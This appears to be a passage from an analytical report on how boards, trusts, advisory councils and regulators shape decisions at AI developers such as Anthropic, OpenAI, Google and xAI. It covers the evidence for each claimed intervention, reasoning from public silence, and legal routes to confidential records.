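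Other features of the Trust also affect its independence. Weinberg and Pau reported that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, enough to give some of them a reason to want another term, though the other trustees, not management, decide who stays. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment in January, it said the trustees choose new members in consultation with the company. Consultation is reasonable for a body that has to work with management, but it gives management a chance to discourage the appointment of someone it expects to cause trouble.

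Barring former trustees from working for Anthropic for a fixed period after they leave the Trust would remove most of the problem. Some critics have gone further and suggested that the Trust employ its own safety researcher, who would own no Anthropic stock and whom Anthropic could not dismiss. This would give trustees a source of information other than management. It would also leave better records, since the researcher's written advice would show what the trustees knew and when.

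## Candidate cases at Google, xAI and among company advisers

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the decisions traced so far, partly because Musk's lawsuit and Anthropic's share sale made so many of their documents public. A list of only well-known cases will misrepresent how often oversight bodies change decisions. Suppose these bodies objected to 20 decisions across the industry and changed five, a success rate of 25%. If the press covered four of the five successes but only three of the 15 failures, a reader would put the rate at four in seven, or 57%. Press coverage can also make the rate look too low, since a dramatic defeat like the reversal of Altman's dismissal attracts more attention than a quiet amendment.

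### Building the list

The best protection is to settle the search method before seeing the results. A researcher picks the developers by size, chooses the years, and runs the same searches for each company, looking for decisions that changed after a body acted, bodies that objected and lost, and bodies that the company closed. People tend to skip the last search because a closed body has no website and no current members to interview. Advisory councils belong in the search too, because they help show how much formal authority matters.

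A candidate case should stay on the list if a dated document from someone involved supports it, or if two reports with separate sources do. The researcher should record which cases they dropped and why. Even a careful list will lack the launches that a body approved without comment, because nobody writes about those. Without full minutes like those in the study of Israeli boards, a list of cases can show that interventions happen, but not how often.

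No well-sourced case has surfaced of a board, committee or advisory panel at Meta or Microsoft objecting to a model, successfully or not, or of either company closing a panel that had objected. Microsoft's closest candidate involves the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and witnesses in Musk's lawsuit disagreed about that case. Meta postponed training its models on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to. But that dispute was about personal data, and grading the case would require the regulator's letters. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the two companies' boards are passive.

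### Google's advisers and DeepMind's bid for independence

Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and closed it nine days later. Walker (2019) presented it as an addition to Google's internal reviews in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. According to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*, Google had asked eight people to advise it on questions such as facial recognition. Within a week, one had declined and Google employees had petitioned against another.

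The council never met. One member, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, described the plan for the first meeting in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019). Members would have spent a day, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them, testing the company's draft face recognition policy.

This council never took a position, so the claim that it changed a decision at Google is "unlikely". The claim that employees changed Google's decision to have the council at all is "likely". The main alternative explanation is pressure from outside critics. In the closing note, Walker blamed only "the current environment", which could mean either. To find out whether losing the council mattered, a researcher could compare the draft face recognition policy with the one Google adopted.

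The same month, Google also disbanded a panel that had reviewed some of DeepMind's health work in Britain since 2016, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. DeepMind is a London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Unlike the advisory council, this panel had three years to raise objections. Whether it changed any of DeepMind's plans is "undetermined", and the way to find out would be to compare its reports with the company's replies.

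DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google and failed, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google could refuse because it already owned DeepMind. Review of DeepMind's work went instead to a board made up mostly of Google executives. The bid is unlikely to have produced a body able to overrule Google.

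According to the LessWrong post *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, sold the company to Google in 2014 on condition that Google would not do something like its recent defence agreement. That agreement lets the US Department of War use Google's models for nearly any purpose, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to prevent it, failed and resigned. Turner is a good witness to that attempt, but the post's account of the sale is weaker evidence because the contract is private. If the condition existed, no independent body had the job of enforcing it.

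Without such a body, DeepMind's separateness depended a good deal on Hassabis's own standing. In August 2026 he moved from chief executive to chairman. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that staff wondered whether this was a promotion or a demotion, and whether Google was moving power to California. Either answer is possible, but the question would not have arisen with a trust or a charity, whose powers do not depend on one person's job title.

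### Grok's images and several authorities at once

Musk's AI company, xAI, opened its Grok chatbot's image tools to all users in December 2025. People used them to make fake sexualised pictures of real women, and researchers warned that some appeared to show children. The attorneys general who took this up were enforcing ordinary criminal and consumer law, not the charity law that gives two of them authority over OpenAI.

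Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted Musk's social network X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect users (Ofcom, 2026). That week the company limited the tool to paying users. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. Also on 14 January, X barred everyone, including paying users, from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing through the Grok account. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that this came after California's announcement and the foreign blocks.

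*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports the company's claim that it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The best evidence against this is the limit on non-paying users, since managers could have barred the pictures for everybody the first time if they had wanted to stop them. Perhaps the paywall was a stopgap while engineers built a filter, and a dated engineering plan would show whether it was.

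Bad publicity is a more serious rival explanation, because the outcry was worldwide. But part of the change looks like a response to law. Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reported that X also promised to block pictures of people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such pictures are illegal. A company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to vary the block according to local law. The claim that the authorities together caused the limits of 14 January is "likely".

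Dividing the credit between them is much harder. The dates rule out some claims. Bonta sent a cease and desist letter on 16 January (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026), two days after the change it might seem to explain. The European Commission opened its formal investigation on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), but its officials were involved earlier. Channels TV reported that they had taken note of "additional measures" X was taking before the company made its statement.

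That detail also weakens California's claim. X announced its measures within hours of Bonta's announcement, and engineers had probably started on them before then. Bonta may have hurried the company into announcing them. The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the new limits were not yet working, as one would expect if X announced them early.

The reach of the change is slight evidence for Ofcom's influence over California's. Virginia later alleged that people could still make the pictures in Grok's separate app and website. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that British law did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service, while Bonta's letter demanded that xAI stop creating them at all. The limits of the change therefore match Ofcom's powers better than California's demands, but they also match the simpler explanation that the pictures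 were publicly visible on X.

Suppose four authorities press a company that will give in once any two of them have acted. No single authority's action is necessary, as in the earlier example of the late chips. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, assigns credit according to how often each authority would tip the decision across every possible order of acting. The second to act always tips it, so each authority gets a quarter of the credit.

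In the second example, the company gives in only when the European Commission and at least one other authority have acted. The Commission's action is decisive unless it comes first, so the Commission gets three quarters of the credit. Each other authority's action is decisive only when it comes second, right after the Commission's, which happens in 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 of the possible orders. The public dates would be the same in both examples. Only messages inside the company could show which authorities its managers feared, so the claim that the authorities jointly changed the decision gets a grade, but their individual shares of the credit are left undecided. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* credits European regulators with X's change of course, which may be right but isn't based on internal messages.

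X's reply to Ofcom of 9 January would be the most useful evidence, since X wrote it before any formal investigation began. A member of the public asked Ofcom for it under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. If the reply already promised a ban that applied to all users, Ofcom's first letter becomes the strongest candidate and California can be ruled out.

How much of the change lasted is also disputed. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026. Virginia called the company's January statements about the limits "false, deceptive or misleading" (OPB, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*, 2026). Both complaints draw heavily on news investigations, so they are not independent of the press coverage as evidence.

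A smaller change at X is easier to trace because only one authority raised the problem. Ofcom reported in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that some accounts without an age check could still reach pornography on X. It told the company, which changed the system immediately. But Ofcom is the only source, and X may have regarded the gap as a bug it would have fixed anyway.

| Claim | Grade | Evidence that could change it |
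|---|---|---|
| The authorities together caused the limits of 14 January | Likely | An engineering plan for the full ban from before 5 January |
| Ofcom, the Commission or the Asian bans caused them alone | Undetermined | X's reply of 9 January |
| California's investigation caused them | Undetermined | Earlier private letters from Bonta's office |
| California's cease and desist letter caused them | Unlikely | None; it came two days later |
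| Ofcom made X close the gap in its age checks | Likely | X's own record of when it found the fault |

### Advisers and ChatGPT's "adult mode"

In October 2025, Altman suggested letting adults use ChatGPT for erotica. The same month, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a panel to "advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy use of AI, but the panel cannot stop a launch.

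OpenAI planned to release adult mode at the start of 2026. In January it briefed the council, whose members unanimously opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access the feature. OpenAI kept working on it. At the start of March it postponed the launch again, to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

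Three of the five links look sound. The council heard about the plan before launch, took a clear position and disagreed with management. The link between its objections and the delay is missing. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* connected the two, but it was based on the same Journal report, so it adds an interpretation and no new evidence.

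The leading alternative explanation for the delay is technical. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages made too many errors, which would have held up the launch whatever the council thought. OpenAI's explanation, that other work mattered more, is also plausible. Attorneys general with power over the company had also warned it the previous autumn about harm to young users. Whether the council caused the delay is "undetermined".

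Advisers can still influence decisions without having authority over them. OpenAI chose these experts, so it could not easily dismiss them as hostile critics. After January it also had a warning on record, which could be used against it in court if a user was later harmed. That risk might lead managers to hold back even if they disagreed with the advice. The evidence would probably be a lawyer's memo, which attorney-client privilege would keep confidential.

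The council may also have changed what OpenAI planned to launch. Engadget reported that adult mode would produce text but no pornographic audio, images or video. Comparing specifications from before and after the January briefing would show whether that limit predated the briefing.

The timing of a later launch would help separate the explanations. If OpenAI releases the feature soon after its age checks become reliable, the technical problem probably caused the delay, and the council's warning about emotional dependence did not stop the launch. If the checks work and OpenAI still holds the feature back, the technical problem no longer explains the delay and the council's warning becomes a more likely cause, though the attorneys general could also be the reason.

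## Drawing conclusions when the record is confidential

For most claims graded "undetermined", a document that would settle the matter probably exists, but the company keeps it private. A researcher who cannot get the document has to judge how much evidence the company's silence provides, then look for anything that might bring the information out.

### Why so little comes out

No law requires a company to publish its board's minutes. Company secretaries write minutes knowing that a court may read them, so they tend to record what directors decided and little of their discussion. Legal privilege protects lawyers' advice from disclosure. Staff sign confidentiality agreements, and until May 2024 OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after reporters exposed them.

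Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites security and commercial sensitivity, the usual reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. As with OpenAI's committee, these reasons justify withholding the documents a committee reads much better than they justify withholding its decisions.

A committee that works well may leave less evidence than one that works badly. If the chair phones the chief executive to say that the members won't accept a launch without another test, management can add the test to its proposal, and the minutes will record a unanimous approval. Similarly, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government requests for surveillance, rejects so few that critics called it a rubber stamp. But in 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate that over three months about 24% of applications had changed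 substantially because of the court's questions or actions.

OpenAI's safety committee may write few documents itself. The agreement for the company to supply the Foundation with staff and resources is private, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to support its oversight of the company. Part-time directors without staff write few memos, so the best record of their requests is probably in the files of the employees who had to answer them.

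### What silence proves

Suppose the probability that a body intervened in a release is 0.3 before anyone looks for news of it, and no news appears. If the body did not intervene, silence is certain. If it did, the probability of silence is 1 − d, where d is the chance that an intervention becomes public. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of an intervention is:

0.3 × (1 − d) / (0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7)

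If 20% of interventions become public, silence lowers the probability only from 0.3 to 0.26. If 90% do, it falls to 0.04.

Silence over more releases is stronger evidence that the body rarely intervenes. If the body intervenes in a share r of releases, and each intervention has a chance d of becoming public, then the chance of hearing about no interventions in 20 releases is (1 − r × d)^20. The highest plausible r, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%, which happens when r × d is about 0.139.

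| Share of interventions that become public | Probability of an intervention after one silent release | Highest plausible rate after 20 silent releases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 | about 70% |
| 50% | 0.18 | about 28% |
| 90% | 0.04 | about 15% |

If 20% of interventions become public, 20 releases with no disclosed intervention are consistent with a committee that changes two launches in three. Lowering that upper limit to 15% of launches would take about 100 such releases. If fewer than about 14% of interventions become public, 20 such releases are consistent even with a committee that changes every launch.

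The disclosure rate depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows of an intervention has a 2% chance of making it public, independently of the others. If 11 people know, the chance that it comes out is 1 − 0.98^11, or about 20%. If 114 people know, it is about 90%. A committee's request for one more test might involve a dozen people, while an order to stop a training run would affect hundreds. The absence of public reports is therefore decent evidence that no major veto occurred, but it tells us almost nothing about whether a committee imposed a minor condition.

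OpenAI provides a little evidence on the rate. In testimony in May 2026, Kolter disclosed two formal requests for delay, neither of which had been publicly attributed to the committee before the trial. A simple way to estimate a rate from so few cases is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25%. Two cases cannot establish much, but they suggest the top row of the table is closer to the truth for this committee than the bottom one.

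All the figures for 20 releases assume that the releases are independent, but they probably aren't, because one company's releases share a committee, a chief executive and a disclosure policy. Suppose a body intervenes in 30% of releases and each intervention has a 50% chance of becoming public. If those chances are independent, the chance of hearing of no interventions across 20 releases is about 4%. But if the company's policy is to disclose either every intervention or none, with equal probability, the chance is about 50%. In that case, twenty silent releases from one secretive company provide little more evidence than one.

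A researcher should therefore ask in each case whether outsiders would have heard. Not For Private Gain presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight of its commitments to the attorneys general, but that presumption is much safer for some commitments than for others. The Foundation must approve any sale of the business's material assets, and outsiders would probably have heard of a large sale. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their duties. There is no public confirmation that they have, but Not For Private Gain points out that nobody would expect any.

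The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the company's Risk Reports and has not asked for one. An audit would be hard to hide because it would involve an outside firm and many employees. The report is therefore fairly good evidence that the trustees have not used this power, but it is no evidence about what they have asked for in private.

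### Records that the law can force out

Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both incorporated in Delaware, which lets stockholders inspect a company's books for a proper purpose. A 2025 amendment lists the records they can normally see, including minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received for their decisions. These are almost exactly the records a researcher wants. But a stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it, and curiosity about whether a committee is effective is not enough. The company can also require confidentiality, so the public usually sees the records only if the stockholder sues and quotes them.

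Stockholders' right to inspect records also covers only their own company's records. Anthropic's stockholders could ask for the minutes of its safety and risk committee, but the trustees' own notes probably belong to the Trust. At OpenAI, the safety committee belongs to the Foundation, which has no stockholders. An investor in the business could at most obtain papers that the committee had shared with the business's board.

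Anthropic took on further disclosure duties when its shares began trading in November 2026. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, Anthropic must now describe the disagreement publicly within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it. If a director leaves and Anthropic makes no such filing, the director probably did not leave over a disagreement that management knew about. The rule did not apply when Jay Kreps resigned from the board in May, because the company was still private, and it does not cover trustees.

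Listed companies must also publish each year how many times the full board and each of its audit, pay and nominating committees met. The rule does not cover safety committees. A company also does not have to announce a decision by its directors unless it would matter to investors.

State AI laws mostly produce records that go to governments first. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. Neither law requires a company to report a committee's decision to delay a release, because that isn't an incident. California also exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous summaries. But if a report became public in a lawsuit, it would show when management knew about a problem, and a researcher could compare that date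 with the date of the committee's first briefing.

SB 53's whistleblower rules could also help establish that a board was informed. Large developers must give staff who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must normally share those concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, "directors" probably refers to the directors of the business, so Kolter and Christiano, the two safety committee members who sit only on the Foundation's board, might not receive this information.

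The law forbids retaliation against those employees if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. It does not protect disclosures to the press. An employee who knows only that managers persuaded a committee to drop a condition may have nothing to report that the law covers. New York protects employees mainly through its general labour law.

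Illinois will go further in 2028, when large developers must begin annual independent audits. How much these audits reveal about a committee's influence will depend on what each company has promised. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules, covers incident reporting and who is responsible for managing risk. An auditor checking such promises would ask for proof that a committee took any step assigned to it. But Not For Private Gain notes that this framework is narrower than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and largely applies to models in outside use. An audit limited to it might miss decisions like the one to restart the hacking tests in July 2026.

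### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting staff from outside organisations work inside their companies, with access to internal models and records. These embedded assessors study models and safeguards, not boards, but they can help a researcher by producing dated findings that a governance body could be expected to act on.

Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can redact non-public information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

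Redaction does not always matter so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic may have removed more from the later assessment because competitors would like to know how far AI speeds up research.

METR also has the right to disclose that redactions happened and whether its findings depended on them, so a reader who sees no such notice can infer that nothing important is missing. Without that right, readers might not be able to tell a heavily redacted report from an unredacted one.

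METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more directly useful for tracing. METR read a private version of the August report and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review, dated 5 November, gives Anthropic's board and trustees a published outside opinion that differs from management's. If the next Risk Report treats the threshold differently, a researcher should check whether a director or trustee asked about it between the review and that report. Managers could also have made the change in direct response to METR.

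OpenAI's programme is narrower. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, but under the terms announced in November, if an employee approaches Apollo Research without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. This seriously limits efforts to trace decisions, because a manager is more likely to explain a changed launch date in a message to colleagues than in a safety report. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

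Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. A reported refusal would be much more informative than ordinary silence, because OpenAI would have declined to confirm a specific statement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary programme but thought it fell well short of Altman's promise.

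Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for the nonprofit research lab to spend six weeks from early December studying OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

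This should produce unusually good evidence. Once Transluce delivers the report, nobody will be able to argue that the committee did not know its contents, so the claim that the committee was informed will pass its hoop test. If the committee then overrules managers on a redaction, Transluce would be an outside witness to both positions. The decision would be about a document rather than a model, but it would still show that the committee is willing to side against management.

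A delay before publication could make it harder to tell what prompted a change. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for security flaws. But if OpenAI repairs a safeguard during that time, the public will learn of the problem and the repair together, and will not know whether the assessor, the committee or a manager prompted the repair. Assessors could avoid this by publishing when they delivered each finding and to whom.

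### Leaks and unnamed sources

People who leak confidential decisions to reporters usually want something from the story. A director might want to look vigilant before a share sale. A manager might want customers to blame a committee for a late product. An employee who thinks the company is reckless might play down a condition the committee imposed. It helps to ask which of these people could have been the source, and whether each would have told the same story if it were false.

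A second source who only heard about a meeting from the first adds no evidence, just as a news outlet adds none by copying another's story. "People familiar with the matter" can mean two people who attended the meeting, or one who attended and another who heard about it from them. A story is therefore much stronger evidence if it specifies that its sources attended or that the reporter saw the minutes.

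A company's denial is not conclusive. In a letter to Altman, the US legislators Warren and Trahan wrote that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board approved the model. Microsoft first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and the press pursued the story. The employee's account was strong evidence partly because it was specific enough for Microsoft to check.

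The letter relied on press reports, so it is not an additional source for the India test. It also shows how a leaked explanation can come to be treated as fact. It said the board had removed Altman partly over "commercializing advances before understanding the consequences", using quotation marks even though the phrase does not appear in the board's announcement. The directors' sworn testimony and WilmerHale's review both attributed his removal to a breakdown of trust.

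Leaks, like press coverage, are biased towards dramatic fights, so even a good collection of them will understate how often governance bodies and managers compromise.

### Four numbers a year

The annual counts suggested earlier for OpenAI (releases reviewed, approved on conditions and delayed) would be more useful with definitions and a count of refusals. A condition should count only if it was not in the plan that management submitted. Delays should include those caused by requests for more data, because Kolter testified that such requests had held up models many times. OpenAI could then disclose a year's decisions in one sentence, such as "The committee reviewed 14 releases, attached new conditions to five, delayed two and refused none."

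With these numbers, researchers could infer much more. If a company reliably published them and reported no conditions, delays or refusals in 20 reviews, the highest plausible rate of formal intervention would be about 14%, compared with 70% if only a fifth of interventions became public. The counts would not show whether a committee's demand caused a change, so they could not raise any single claim to "shown". They would help researchers, and a stockholder or attorney general with the power to demand records, decide where to look.

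Not For Private Gain wants much more from OpenAI's annual report, including when and how the committee used its authority, what it knew before the Hugging Face attack and whether it reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Those details would be better evidence than counts, but each would require a separate argument about security, and a company can delay all of them by contesting one. Counts are easier to demand every year from every developer.

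Confidential decisions can still be counted publicly. The federal courts publish how many applications the US surveillance court, which deals with classified cases, grants, modifies and denies each year. If a company had only three major releases in a year, similar figures could let everyone guess which one its committee delayed. But the model would usually be on sale by then, and if it were not, the company could publish the figures a year late.

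Readers may also misjudge a committee that refused nothing. It might be timid, or managers might have learned what it will accept. Counting conditions as well as refusals helps, as Walton's figure did for the surveillance court, but it misses the safeguards that managers add because they expect an objection.

The more serious objection is that committees and managers might change their behavior if the numbers were published. A committee that wanted to look active could attach trivial conditions to every approval. Managers could leave an obvious safeguard out of their plan so that the committee could add it, or clear everything with the chair beforehand and report no conditions at all. A researcher could not detect any of this from the totals, but an outside auditor could detect it by comparing the plan management submitted with its earlier drafts. The audits that Illinois will require from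 2028 would be well suited to this comparison.
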